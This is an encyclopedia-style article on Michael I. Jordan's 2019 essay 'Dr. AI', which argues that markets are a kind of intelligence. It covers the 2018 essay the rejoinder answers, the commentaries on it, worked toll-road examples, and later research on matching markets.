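# Michael I. Jordan's "Dr. AI or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Economics"

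## The 2018 essay and the eleven commentaries on it

"Dr. AI or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Economics" is a short essay on artificial intelligence (AI) and markets by the American computer scientist and statistician Michael I. Jordan. It appeared in July 2019 in the first issue of the *Harvard Data Science Review*. The title plays on Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. Jordan became known for his work in machine learning and statistics at the University of California, Berkeley. The BBVA Foundation, which awarded him a science prize for 2024, describes him as an emeritus professor there and a senior researcher at Inria, the French national institute for digital science, where he heads a chair in "Markets and Machine Learning".

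"Dr. AI" is Jordan's reply to eleven commentaries on his longer 2018 essay, "Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet". The *Harvard Data Science Review* republished that essay in 2019 together with the commentaries. "Dr. AI" makes a case for economics but doesn't include the complaint about AI that led Jordan to make it.

A few terms recur in the exchange. Machine learning is the design of algorithms that use data to make predictions and help make decisions. Examples include bank fraud filters and recommendation systems, which suggest items to a user based on the behaviour of similar users. Microeconomics is the study of how people and firms choose when goods are scarce, and how prices coordinate their choices. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works out which rules would lead self-interested participants to it. For example,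 a seller who wants a painting to go to whoever values it most can sell it to the highest bidder at the price of the second-highest bid. No bidder then gains by misstating what the painting is worth to them.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches or surpasses people across cognitive tasks. In 2018, Jordan used the phrase "human-imitative AI" for the aim of building a machine that thinks as a person does. The two ideas are close, but a machine might match people at every task without thinking like them.

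### The ultrasound

The 2018 essay first came out on the blogging site Medium, on 19 April according to New Savanna (2018), a blog that reprinted passages from it. Near the start, Jordan describes an ultrasound scan his wife had during pregnancy fourteen years earlier. A geneticist pointed to white spots around the fetus's heart, said they were markers for Down syndrome, and told the couple the risk had gone up to one in 20. They could find out for certain through amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb for testing, but the procedure had a roughly one in 300 chance of killing the fetus.

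Jordan looked for the source of these numbers. A British study from a decade earlier had established that the spots, which reflect a build-up of calcium, predicted Down syndrome. But the clinic's imaging machine had a few hundred more pixels per square inch than the study's. Jordan told the geneticist that the spots were probably noise. The geneticist replied that this would explain a rise in Down syndrome diagnoses a few years earlier, when the new machine arrived. The couple declined the amniocentesis and had a healthy girl.

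Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how a sound study could yield a bad number. The odds of Down syndrome after the scan equal the odds before it multiplied by a ratio, which is how often the spots appear in affected fetuses divided by how often they appear in unaffected ones. The British researchers had measured that ratio on coarser images. If a sharper machine shows white specks in many more healthy fetuses, the ratio falls towards one and the spots carry almost no information. The quoted risk of one in 20 is fifteen times the risk from the procedure. Without the evidence of the spots, the figure drops back to whatever the mother's risk was before the scan, which may leave amniocentesis as the greater danger.

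Jordan describes what went wrong as a problem of "provenance", a term he borrows from database research. It covers where data arose, what inferences people drew from them, and how far those inferences apply to the case at hand. A trained statistician can work this out for one patient. Jordan wanted a medical system that would do it for everyone without needing an expert for each patient, but found that his education had not taught him the principles for building one.

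The story is weak evidence because its only outside support is the geneticist's remark. Jordan also infers that many thousands of people around the world received the same diagnosis that day and that a number of babies died needlessly, but he bases this on a back-of-the-envelope calculation that the essay does not set out. The story works better as an illustration. The people did their jobs and the machine worked as intended, and a better machine, given the same image and the same study, would have produced the same figure of one in 20.

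### Three aims under one name

Jordan thinks the public debate went wrong because the acronym "AI" covered three kinds of work. Human-imitative AI is the oldest, and "artificial intelligence" originally meant only this. Intelligence augmentation (IA) uses computation and data to extend what people can do. Search engines, for example, extend memory, and translation software extends the ability to communicate. Jordan coined the name "intelligent infrastructure" (II) for webs of data, computation and physical things that support people across a whole society. His example, again medical, is a system that links doctors, devices, genetic data and the research literature, and keeps track of provenance and reliability much as the banking system keeps track of payments.

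Jordan backs his complaint about the name with history. Most of what people called AI in 2018 had been called machine learning for decades, and companies such as Amazon were already using it for fraud detection and supply chains around the turn of the century. Backpropagation, the algorithm that trains neural networks, first arose in control theory in the 1950s and 1960s, and engineers used it early on to plan the thrusts of the Apollo spacecraft. John McCarthy had coined "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, apparently to distinguish a research programme based on logic from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, which drew on statistics and control theory. Wiener's programme came to dominate, but under McCarthy's label. Jordan minded this irony less than its effect, which was that people took success at prediction for progress towards a thinking machine.

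The essay's central claim is that success in human-imitative AI is neither sufficient nor necessary for solving the problems of IA and II. Jordan uses self-driving cars to show why it is not sufficient. If engineers gave every car the skills of a human driver, a city would still be full of separate drivers, each relying on its own view of the road. Jordan expects a good transport system to work more like air traffic control, though it would be far more complex. Data would flow among all the vehicles and statistical models would inform fine-grained decisions, none of which requires copying a human driver.

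Jordan questions whether human-imitative AI is necessary. Others argue that a machine with human intelligence, once built, will solve the remaining problems for us. Jordan asks whether people who wanted chemical factories should have first created an artificial chemist and left it to work out how to build one. Chemical engineers did not do this, and civil engineers did not begin with an artificial bricklayer.

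The precedent of chemical engineering is weaker than it looks. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have built an artificial chemist, so the history shows only what people did without that option and leaves open whether it would have been a good one. Jordan also replies that human beings are poor at some kinds of reasoning and did not evolve to make decisions for millions of people at once. Someone might answer that a machine could imitate human intelligence and also correct its faults, at any scale. Jordan calls this science fiction, and no basis for a strategy. That is a judgement about how far the technology would get, and the necessity argument depends heavily on it. The argument about cars depends on it much less, because however well a machine drives, somebody or something still has to design the system in which it drives.

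In the essay's one explicit forecast, Jordan wrote that intelligence augmentation would remain essential because "for the foreseeable future" computers would not match people in reasoning abstractly about real-world situations. He gave no date or test, but he listed problems he regarded as unsolved in 2018, which give readers something more definite to check the forecast against. They include bringing meaning and reasoning into language processing, inferring cause and effect, and building systems that form and pursue long-term goals.

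Jordan proposed a new branch of engineering. People put up buildings and bridges before civil engineering existed, and some collapsed. Jordan argued that companies and governments were likewise combining working parts into systems that make inferences and decisions for whole societies, without principles for how to combine them. The new discipline would rest on ideas such as information, algorithm, uncertainty and inference, as chemical engineering rests on chemistry. Because most of the data would come from people, it would also need the social sciences and the humanities. A month after the essay appeared, the Computing Community Consortium (2018), which represents computing researchers in the United States, highlighted this part of it and stressed the "essential role" that Jordan gave to universities in bringing these fields together.

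The 2018 essay has only a few sentences on economics. Jordan lists technical problems that arise in intelligent infrastructure (II) but get little attention in human-imitative AI, including knowledge that is scattered and changes fast, people about whom there is little data, and the difficulty of sharing data between competitors. The list ends with incentives and pricing. Jordan writes there that II can create markets as well as provide a service, and that music, literature and journalism badly need markets in which data analysis connects producers with consumers. The rejoinder builds on this passage.

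### The commentaries

Thirteen people wrote the eleven commentaries, and few of them came from the same field. Rodney Brooks and Maja Matarić are roboticists. Gregory Crane is a classicist who builds digital libraries of Greek and Latin texts. Maria Fasli and Rebecca Willett work in computer science and data science, and Brendan McCord had worked on AI strategy for the US Department of Defense. Candès, Duchi and Sabatti (2019), all Stanford researchers, jointly wrote *Comments on Michael Jordan’s Essay “The AI Revolution Hasn’t Happened Yet”*. The other four commentaries are by Andrew Lo, Barbara Grosz, Max Welling and the Stanford statistician David Donoho.

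Donoho criticized the middle term of Jordan's scheme, intelligence augmentation. *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* (2019), a post by the economist Timothy Taylor on his blog Conversable Economist, quotes the core of the argument. Donoho wrote that over the previous decade people had learned to record their own actions on certain tasks and reuse the recordings to make new decisions. These decisions score as well as human ones, perhaps better, since they are not affected by fatigue or impulse. Donoho calls this "recycled intelligence" and argues that it does not deserve to be called augmentation, because it adds nothing to the range of things people can do. Donoho also considers it risky, since it may give systematically wrong answers. Donoho's example is the spellchecker, which for a careful speller is as likely to introduce a memorable mistake as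 to remove one.

Jordan counts translation software as augmentation, but by Donoho's standard it recycles, because it learns from texts that human translators produced. Donoho compares the software with what any human could do, while Jordan compares it with what the individual user could do. A translation program does nothing beyond human ability, but it lets a person who knows no Korean read a Korean newspaper, and for most practical purposes Jordan's standard seems more useful. Donoho's warning about systematic error applies under either standard. Taylor connects that warning to the ultrasound story, which is a close but imperfect match. The British study recorded measurements of fetuses rather than doctors' decisions, but in both cases someone takes a pattern from the setting that produced it and applies it in another where it may fail.

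In the rejoinder, Jordan proposes relying less on recorded data. He argues that what people want depends on the moment and the circumstances, and that no company can collect enough data to know it. A better system, in his view, would let people show what they want through their choices. This would address one source of systematic error, outdated or mistaken guesses about preferences. It would not help in the ultrasound case, where the parents' wishes were clear and the error concerned the machine.

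Lo, a financial economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted researchers to model human frailty as well as human intelligence. Lo makes a similar case about personal investing in *Why robo-advisers need artificial stupidity*, where smarter algorithms cannot yet stop people from making bad decisions. A robo-adviser, a program that manages a client's savings, may compute an excellent portfolio and still fail the client who panics in a crash and sells everything. Its designers need a good account of panic to prevent such sales.

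Jordan and Lo largely agree about how people behave, since the 2018 essay already gave human lapses and biases as a reason not to treat the mind as the only model. They disagree about the remedy. A program that foresees a client's panic must know a good deal about the client, and Jordan objects in the rejoinder that a company gathering such knowledge would come uncomfortably close to prying into private thoughts. He therefore leaves the decision with the person in the moment, which is when a panicking investor chooses worst. Jordan does grant that markets need regulation, and that finding the right rules takes time and experience. But regulation protects people more from bad markets than from their own bad choices, and on the narrower question of protecting people from their own choices, Lo has the stronger argument.

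In *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article "Artificial Intelligence"*, Grosz (2019), a Harvard computer scientist, agrees with Jordan's main point. Grosz credits Jordan with showing that many people had lost sight of how rich human intelligence is and had failed to separate foundational understanding from engineering, and considers the call for an engineering discipline whose systems "work as claimed" his most important point. Grosz also thinks Jordan left out a lesson from history and a crucial dimension of the engineering challenge, both of which should inform the new discipline. In the rejoinder, Jordan defines the discipline more broadly than in 2018. He gives microeconomics equal standing with computer science and statistics, and asks for new thinking in the social, legal and policy spheres to accompany the data analysis, but he develops only the economic addition at length.

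In *Artificial Intelligence versus Intelligence Engineering*, Welling (2019), a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, compares two enterprises that the public tends to conflate, and names both in the title. Jordan had declined in 2018 to name the new discipline, and was willing to accept "AI" as a placeholder so long as people remembered its limits. In the rejoinder he still puts "AI" in quotation marks, as the current label for a blend of computer science and statistics. He did not move towards the older ambition, and again describes the task as building a new branch of engineering, at least as grand in scope as chemical engineering was when it began.

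The dispute over the term "AI" matters because the name affects how people reason about the technology. Conversable Economist gives an example from labour economics. If AI is machine learning, and machine learning is prediction, then an economist can study its effect on employment by asking which tasks in a job consist of predicting something, as Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb did in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2019. An economist who takes AI to mean an artificial person would instead ask which workers it replaces outright.

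"Revolution" is the more ambiguous of the two words in Jordan's title, and the essay supports two readings of the claim that it has not happened yet. The first is that machines do not yet reason as people do, so talk of an "AI revolution" is premature. The second is that the revolution would be a proper engineering discipline for systems that learn from data, which nobody had founded. Jordan held both views in 2018, but the first could become false while the second stayed true, if machines learned to reason and the engineering remained as makeshift as before. Candès and colleagues quote a shortened title that puts "AI" in front of "Revolution", which favours the first reading.

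Both readings leave in place one assumption of human-imitative AI, that the human mind is the only intelligence to learn from. In the rejoinder, Jordan asks what else on Earth is intelligent, and his answer is the market.

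## The 2019 essay: markets as a kind of intelligence

Most of the commentators accepted Jordan's framing, and his rejoinder begins with the two who did not, McCord and Lo. McCord had asked whether researchers should take the brain or something else as their guide, and wrote that it was "exceedingly difficult to imagine what other intelligence there could be". Jordan replies that it is not so difficult, and uses a science fiction scenario to argue the point.

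### The Martian argument

Jordan imagines Martian computer scientists who want to make their clunky computers more intelligent and look down at Earth for something to copy. His argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Human brains are intelligent, but their principles are obscure. A brain has about a hundred billion neurons, each a complicated cell, and the intelligence comes from the network and not from any single neuron.
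2. Brains evolved to do some things well and others badly, so they may not suit Martian problems.
3. In any city, nearly every restaurant has the ingredients for every dish it offers, day in and day out. This comes from local decisions by small participants, each with a sliver of the information.
4. The food supply adapts, withstands shocks, works at small and large scale, and has gone on working for thousands of years.
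5. Anything that does all this is intelligent "by any reasonable definition".
6. Therefore Earth offers a second kind of intelligence to learn from, and its principles are less mysterious than the brain's.

The fifth premise is the weak one, because it moves from "works well" to "is intelligent". A forest also adapts to the weather, survives the loss of many trees, grows at any scale and has lasted far longer than any market, yet few people would call it intelligent. Jordan might, since he suspects there are other kinds of intelligence. But he also applies two standards. He credits brains with forming abstractions, giving meaning to what they perceive, and reasoning. As far as anyone can tell, a city's food supply as a whole does none of these things, and it counts as intelligent only by the separate list in the fourth premise.

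Jordan needs the word "intelligence" to answer McCord, who asked about it, but his engineering advice doesn't depend on calling the market intelligent. Someone who prefers to call it a coordination mechanism can still study how it keeps kitchens stocked, and can accept everything Jordan later proposes about roads and restaurants.

Calling the market a computer doesn't settle much either. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* recalls that the Polish economist Oskar Lange had already likened it to a pre-electronic computer. Lange concluded that electronic computers could do the market's job instead. Jordan wants computers to help run markets, and to rule out Lange's conclusion he also needs a claim about what information a central computer can obtain.

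Another difficulty is that markets consist of people, so Martians who cannot copy a brain might seem unable to copy a market either. Jordan answers that many market decisions "do not require very much of the human", and that engineers can mimic those. A very simple program could reorder onions when the bin runs low, as a cook does, but judging whether a new supplier is honest is harder. Jordan doesn't ask how much of a market's success depends on the harder decisions.

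The observation about food is open to dispute too. In *Organizations and Markets* (1991), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, also imagined a Martian approaching Earth, with a telescope that shows firms as solid green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. In a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Some Ruminations from Mars on Organizations and Informal Jobs* (2020), the Martian reports home about "large green areas interconnected by red lines". Most people in a developed economy are employees, who spend their days taking direction inside a firm and seldom trade on their own account. Simon thought "organizational economies" a better name than market economies.

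Simon's point applies to groceries. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes how Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. Central managers, rather than local ones, decided what each store would stock and in what quantities. A Martian who saw only the full shelves could not tell whether prices or central managers had determined what was on them. Walmart still operates within a market, since it buys from suppliers and competes with other chains. But the Martians have at least two models besides the brain, the market and the centrally managed firm, and Jordan presents only the market.

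### The route to the airport

Jordan wants microeconomics to be a "first-class citizen" alongside computer science and statistics. His reason is a defect in recommendation systems, which he admires but calls "prediction machines" and therefore a limited kind of intelligence. A bookseller's website can safely suggest the same title to any number of customers, because the publisher can print more copies. But restaurants and roads have limited space, so a recommendation that is good for one person can become bad when thousands follow it.

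Jordan's main example is an app that recommends routes to the airport. The app is harmless and perhaps useful when few people use it, but with many users it will probably send large numbers of them down the same road. Jordan gives no figures, so the ones below are invented.

Suppose 100 drivers leave for the airport. The highway takes 20 minutes plus half a minute for every driver on it, or 20 + 0.5x minutes for x drivers. A back road always takes 60 minutes. If a navigation app sends everyone to the highway, the trip takes 70 minutes, ten more than on the back road. If drivers choose freely, they switch until the two routes take equally long. That happens with 80 drivers on the highway, because 20 + 0.5 × 80 = 60. Everyone then takes 60 minutes, the same as if there were no highway.

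Suppose 40 of the drivers are in a hurry and value a minute at $1, while the other 60 value it at $0.20. The road's operator charges $10 for the highway. With 40 drivers on it, the highway takes 40 minutes, which saves each of them 20 minutes. That time is worth $20 to a driver in a hurry but only $4 to any of the others, so only the 40 pay the toll. They each gain $10 after paying it, and the operator collects $400. The other 60 still need an hour, so nobody is worse off than under free choice.

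The app could also thin the traffic by picking 40 drivers at random for the highway. This would save the same 800 minutes, but on average only 16 of the 40 would be in a hurry, and the saved time would be worth $416 instead of $800. Jordan argues against assigning people to routes "willy-nilly" because of this difference.

Evidence on real navigation apps gives him partial support. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility* (2017) models traffic on Interstate 210 in California and the roads beside it. As more motorists in the model use routing apps, travel times on the different routes converge, as expected when drivers choose freely, and traffic does not all crowd onto one road. *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (2024), by Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, simulates the morning peak in three Italian cities while varying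 the share of drivers who follow an app. In Rome, carbon dioxide emissions per vehicle fell at first as app use grew, but with four of the six services they then rose above the level without any app, by as much as 9.1% for Bing Maps. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services continued to reduce emissions as use grew, by 19 to 22% when everyone used them.

The pattern Jordan described does occur, but it depends on the city and the service. The Italian simulations may also exaggerate it, because the researchers requested routes for future dates, so the apps relied on typical traffic and could not react to jams they had caused. TomTom's eco-routing service, which weighs fuel use on each trip, showed much the same trend as the others. This result supports Jordan more than the headline figures do, because better advice to each driver separately did not solve a problem that all the drivers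 create together.

Jordan's premise that some people are in more of a hurry than others on a given day has good support. In *The Value of Urgency*, Bento, Roth and Waxman (2024) studied toll lanes in Los Angeles and estimated that urgency accounted for 87% of what drivers would pay. This part did not grow with the minutes saved, because it reflected the penalty for arriving late. A driver about to miss a flight, for example, pays to catch it, whether the toll lane saves eight minutes or twelve. The fixed price per minute in the example above is therefore too simple.

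The real weakness of the scheme is that what a driver will pay also depends on income. Suppose one of the 60 is a cleaner who will lose a day's wages by arriving late but can spare only $8. The cleaner stays on the slow road despite being in as much of a hurry as anyone. The operator could divide the $400 equally among the 100 drivers, giving each $4 without changing the incentive to choose either road, but the cleaner might still find the toll too high. Jordan writes that drivers would pay "in some currency", which leaves room for giving every driver the same monthly allowance of road credits, so that spending them would reflect urgency and not wealth. He doesn't develop the idea. Elsewhere in the rejoinder he says a fair system should respect everyone's "utilities", the economist's term for how much outcomes matter to people, but a money toll measures those only roughly.

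### What a company can know

Instead of using tolls, a company might try to work out for itself who is in a hurry. Jordan thinks the big technology companies make this mistake. They carry over from advertising the assumption that the computer should discover what users want by gathering as much information about them as possible. Jordan calls this "absurd" for most real-world decisions. He sees "no way" for companies to collect enough data, and thinks people would not want them to.

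The first closely resembles an argument that the economist Friedrich Hayek made in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), though Jordan does not cite it. Arguing against central planning, Hayek wrote that the knowledge an economy needs never exists in one place. Much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are sailing half empty. A planning board cannot get this knowledge from statistics, because statisticians must lump together things that differ in ways that matter. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot", who can learn from prices what he needs to know about everyone else. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine closed or a new use appeared. Similarly, a driver in the airport example needs to know only the toll and the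 likely delay, and nothing about the other 99 drivers.

Hayek thought people had stumbled upon the price system without understanding it, whereas Jordan wants engineers to design new markets. Whoever designs one must decide which offers people see and what they may bid, which centralizes a good deal of power again.

McCord came to admire Hayek. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, lists McCord as founder of the Cosmos Institute. In a talk excerpted in Opportunity Now's *AI entrepreneur–philosopher on how the free market consolidates individuals' knowledge*, he describes the market as an impersonal way for people to use knowledge they do not possess. He compares such orders to an ant hill, which no single ant has in mind. This is close to Jordan's answer to him, although McCord does not call the market an intelligence.

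Brynjolfsson and Hitzig offer the strongest challenge to the claim about what companies can know. In their economic model, a headquarters and two local managers divide ownership of a business. When only the managers can hold local knowledge, they should own the assets, as Hayek's argument implies. If AI can record that knowledge and pass it on, central ownership does better whenever λ > 1 + 3α, where λ is the factor by which joint direction from headquarters raises the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of that value a manager could achieve alone. If α is one half, for example, central ownership does better when joint direction multiplies the value by more than 2.5. Better AI gives headquarters the local knowledge it needs to use this gain, but doesn't itself raise λ in this part of the model.

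The model is about firms and their managers, so it applies to Jordan's drivers only by analogy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also acknowledge that prediction works less well when preferences are highly idiosyncratic, though they expect the human advantage there to shrink. Still, Jordan's "no way" was too strong, because a phone that holds its owner's boarding pass and calendar can already make a fair guess about whether the owner is in a hurry.

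His objection to prying is at least as strong when prediction improves, since a company that can guess private wishes has more information to misuse. But markets collect private information too. Every toll payment records how much a driver valued time on a particular morning, and an operator that keeps these records for a year will know a lot about its customers. A market protects privacy only if rules limit what the operator keeps, and Jordan does not discuss such rules.

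### Two-way markets

Jordan's alternative is a market in which recommendation systems show each side to the other. In his restaurant example, an ordinary app might send a whole neighbourhood to the same popular place. In a two-way market, software would use a diner's tastes, budget and location to pick a few suitable restaurants from tens of thousands, and would also show those restaurants suitable diners. A half-empty restaurant on a wet Tuesday could offer those diners a discount, while a full one would offer nothing. Restaurants and diners could each act on what they know, such as how many tables are free or how hungry they are, without having to explain it to the platform.

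Jordan thinks this is where his proposal goes beyond classical microeconomics. The standard model assumes that buyers already know what is for sale, but a diner facing tens of thousands of restaurants needs machine learning to find the few worth considering. Jordan objects to letting the prediction make the final choice, but he cannot object to collecting preferences altogether, because his proposal still requires data about the diner. Later researchers developed formal models of how participants in such markets learn what they want, a problem the rejoinder does not address.

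Jordan suggests that street segments could "bid on drivers". These bids are harder to make sense of than a restaurant's, because a restaurant has an owner who wants customers. A city or a company would have to decide what a street is bidding for. The goal might be shorter journeys, cleaner air or revenue, and each would produce different prices.

He then extends the idea to music, writing and clothing. Few people have any direct connection with the musicians they listen to, and Jordan believes that markets linking producers with consumers would create jobs and "unleash creativity". He offers no evidence for this. The case for a music market also differs from the case for a road market, because a million people can stream one song without causing congestion. The problem in music is that the musician may earn very little, and a better match with listeners helps only if they then pay.

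Jordan blames current business models, arguing that platforms depend on advertising because they don't provide enough economic value directly to consumers. This explanation is doubtful. Search engines are funded largely by advertising, yet Jordan had praised them in 2018 for extending people's memory. A company may give away a valuable service because another user costs it almost nothing and a fee would drive many away. Jordan is more persuasive about incentives. A platform that earns its money from advertisers gains by predicting what its users will do, whether or not the predictions help those users. In his reply to Welling, he accuses industry of promising that "AI will solve the problem" in order to avoid rethinking such a business model. He says he has a particular company in mind but doesn't name it.

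Jordan writes that leaving markets out of large information systems is like trying to develop civil engineering "while ignoring gravity". The comparison fits scarcity better than markets. A road has limited room whatever the designers of a navigation app intend, and drivers will respond to delays whether or not anyone planned for it. But markets, unlike gravity, have alternatives, since a city can ration road space by lottery or queue instead of by price.

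Jordan uses the same comparison with gravity to concede that markets fail. Gravity sometimes brings down people and bridges, and engineers learn to tame it, as regulators must learn to tame markets. The comparison is imperfect because firms, unlike gravity, look for ways around the rules. The airport example shows how much can depend on those rules. An operator free to set its own toll would charge just under $20. The same 40 drivers would use the highway at the same speed, but nearly all of the $800 gain would go to the operator. Jordan calls for research into regulation but does not name a particular rule.

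### Danger from AI

The title plays on Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bomb*, replacing the bomb with economics. Jordan never explains the joke. The essay doesn't argue that worries about AI are foolish, though a reader might take the title to mean that.

Jordan opens by complaining that much public discussion of AI resembled "far-out science fiction". He grants that such fiction lets people think about possible long-term consequences, but asks everyone to "return to the current century". He doesn't examine any scenario in which people lose control of a powerful machine, or give reasons for thinking it impossible. The closest he comes is his remark that science is very far from understanding thought. That isn't reassuring, because people can have a powerful system before they understand it. Markets are an example. By Hayek's account, people relied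 on the price system long before anyone understood it.

The harms Jordan mentions are more immediate: congestion, bias, unfairness, and services that put people out of work. He showed more concern about independent machines in a later conference talk, calling autonomy "a secondary goal at best, given the many attendant dangers" (Jordan, 2023).

Jordan calls the scientific study of the brain one of the grandest challenges science has undertaken, and the engineering that goes with it, human-imitative AI, "equally grand and worthy". He does not ask anyone to stop working on human-imitative AI, but he objects, as he did in 2018, that people treat it as the main goal of information technology.

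Jordan wanted to give up the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought the test had been useful to philosophy, but that it rewarded fakery and was a poor measure of engineering progress. He accepted Donoho's term "recycled intelligence" for systems that learn from recorded human decisions. He added a second kind of intelligence for programs such as AlphaGo, the Go-playing system that improved by trying vast numbers of moves in simulation and keeping those that succeeded. He found it inexplicable that many people selling these techniques believed they were close to the goal Turing and McCarthy had set.

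Jordan therefore predicted that, after more data and more trial and error, some of them would soon "trumpet that they have solved the Turing test". This forecast is about publicity, so it could come true whether or not a machine had passed the test. He had already decided that the announcement would be a "public relations spectacle".

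## Responses and follow-up research, 2019 to 2024

The rejoinder drew little published criticism, as critics mostly responded to the 2018 essay. Jordan developed the market proposal mainly in technical papers with colleagues, which he brought together into one programme in 2025.

The economist Timothy Taylor discussed the rejoinder on his blog, Conversable Economist, in the month it appeared. He quoted the argument at length because he could not summarize it briefly without distorting it. He could think of "all sorts of issues and concerns" to raise, but found that the argument had "an interesting force and plausibility". He did not say what the concerns were or test the argument.

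*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, August 2019) makes much of the same argument. It sets out research priorities on behalf of two bodies that represent computing and AI researchers. A passage on machine learning and markets likens markets to networks of neurons and uses the airport example.

The passage cites nobody, and the similarity is weak evidence that the rejoinder had persuaded anyone. Jordan attended the workshop on "self-aware learning", the part of the roadmap that contains the passage, and may have contributed the example himself. That part also recommends tracking provenance so that a system can detect when someone has upgraded a sensor, which would have helped in the ultrasound case.

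The roadmap goes beyond the rejoinder by describing possible markets in which learning systems compete and the most useful ones earn the profits. It also allows AI systems to represent people in a market, and expresses the hope that within 15 years people will spend less time on small purchases. Jordan wanted drivers to decide for themselves how much of a hurry they were in. Software that decides for them has to know or guess this, which raises his concern about prying again unless the software is accountable to the driver and keeps the data private.

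### The debate with Hanson

Stephen José Hanson, a psychologist who runs a brain imaging centre at Rutgers University, wrote "AI: Nope, the revolution is here and this time it is the real thing", a rebuttal of the 2018 essay. He and Jordan then debated on video in June 2021. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) includes the transcript.

Hanson's best evidence was that neural networks worked even though their makers could not explain why. He recalled Google researchers showing him a translation system with phenomenal results at a conference, which he dated to 2017. When he asked how it dealt with syntax, they said they didn't know much about that and were not really working with a linguist. Hanson found this frightening. Jordan replied that he didn't think the system would be very successful in the real world, and Hanson pointed out, correctly, that people were already using it. Jordan, who had himself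 counted translation software as augmentation in 2018, moved on to business models and praised Amazon for connecting producers with consumers.

Hanson also argued that abilities can emerge without anyone designing them. His example was Gerald Tesauro, who trained a backgammon program on his own play. Hanson asked what would happen when a better player came along. Tesauro later had two networks play each other for about a month, and reported that the program was beating him and he didn't know how. Jordan answered that a crowd of people can also produce something new, as when thousands of high jumpers had rolled over the bar until Dick Fosbury went over backwards. The two examples are compatible, and neither gives a reason to prefer one source of novelty over the other.

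Jordan called DeepMind's game-playing programs a "parlour trick", though one built on beautiful mathematics. He praised its work on protein folding as a real contribution to knowledge, but refused to call it AI because it combined optimization with biological knowledge. If every useful result counts as engineering, none can count in favour of AI. His objection to DeepMind's stated strategy of solving intelligence first and using it to solve everything else doesn't depend on how he defines AI. The folding researchers had made progress on a specific problem without waiting for a general intelligence.

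Hanson came closest to criticizing the market proposal when he asked whether designers should moderate extremes of inequality, since in a capitalist system one person can be a billionaire while another is homeless. Jordan replied that "a market is not one kind of thing". A market that matches kidneys with patients, for example, can and should have regulations. This answers the charge that markets must produce extreme inequality, but leaves open who would set the limits. Jordan also said that markets limit the effect bad actors can have, though his later work on drug trials shows that this depends heavily on the rules.

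By then Jordan admitted that he had "lost the terminology battle". Earlier in 2021 he had returned to the subject in an *IEEE Spectrum* interview, "Stop calling everything AI". He told Hanson that he now disliked the word "autonomy" more than "intelligence", and repeated his comparison with air traffic control.

Jordan and six others, including the economist Daron Acemoglu, also criticize autonomy as a goal for AI in the discussion paper *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021). They object to what they call "actually existing AI", the pursuit of machines that surpass people and act independently, under the control of a small group of engineers. They calculate that Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, which had a staff of about 150, was roughly as much per employee as Soviet investment in 1975 per employee of the state planning agency. The comparison shows how few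 people directed the money, but unlike the Soviet planners, who ran a whole economy, OpenAI had competitors and could fail.

The paper supports Jordan's complaint about AI more than his remedy. Its examples of success include Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy project, neither of which is a market. Its authors also acknowledge that they disagree on many things. Much of its economic evidence concerns automation in general, such as the slowdown in US productivity growth that began in the mid-1970s, decades before DeepMind and OpenAI existed.

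### Learning whom to work with

A month before the rejoinder came out, *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets* (Liu, Mania and Jordan, 2019) had presented a mathematical model of a market in which people must learn by trial what they want while competing for it. Like the rejoinder, it mentions restaurants with limited seats and streets with limited room.

The "bandits" are slot machines. A gambler who faces several machines can learn which pays best only by playing them, and each play on a poor machine could have gone to a better one. In Liu and colleagues' model, many gamblers share the machines, and each machine can serve only one gambler at a time. The model also gives each machine a ranking of the gamblers.

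Online freelancing is one of their applications. Each employer has a stream of similar tasks and doesn't know in advance how well each worker will do them. Each worker can take one task at a time and has a fixed ranking of employers. The platform knows these rankings, so only the employers have anything to learn.

The aim is a stable matching, in which no employer and worker would both prefer each other to their current partners. In 1962, David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a method for finding one. Every employer makes an offer to its favourite worker, and each worker keeps the best offer and rejects the others. Rejected employers then try the next worker on their lists, until no employer has another offer to make. When a market has several stable matchings, this method finds the one that is best for every employer and worst for every worker.

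Gale and Shapley assumed that employers know their own preferences. In the new model they don't, so the platform repeats the method in every round:

1. Each employer scores each worker by the average quality of past work plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is √(3 ln t / 2T), where t is the number of the round and T is how often the employer has used that worker. An untried worker gets an infinite score.
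2. Each employer sends the platform a ranking of the workers, but not the scores.
3. The platform applies the Gale–Shapley method to these rankings and the workers' own, and assigns the tasks.
4. Each employer sees how good the work was and updates its average for that worker.

The bonus leads employers to try workers they know little about, and it shrinks with experience.

Liu and colleagues measure success by "regret", the value an employer would expect from working with its stable match in all n rounds minus the value it can expect while learning. They prove that regret grows no faster than the logarithm of n, so the average loss per round falls towards zero.

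How quickly it falls depends on how much the workers differ in quality. The proof limits how often an employer gets the worse of two given workers when the better one would have accepted the job. On average, this happens at most 5 + 6 ln(n)/Δ² times in n rounds, where Δ is the difference in the workers' quality and the random variation in a single task is about one unit. If Δ is 0.5, the limit is about 171 of the first 1,000 rounds and 337 of the first million. If Δ is 0.1, the limit for the first 1,000 rounds is about 4,150, which is more than the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing. The full bound is the sum of many such terms.

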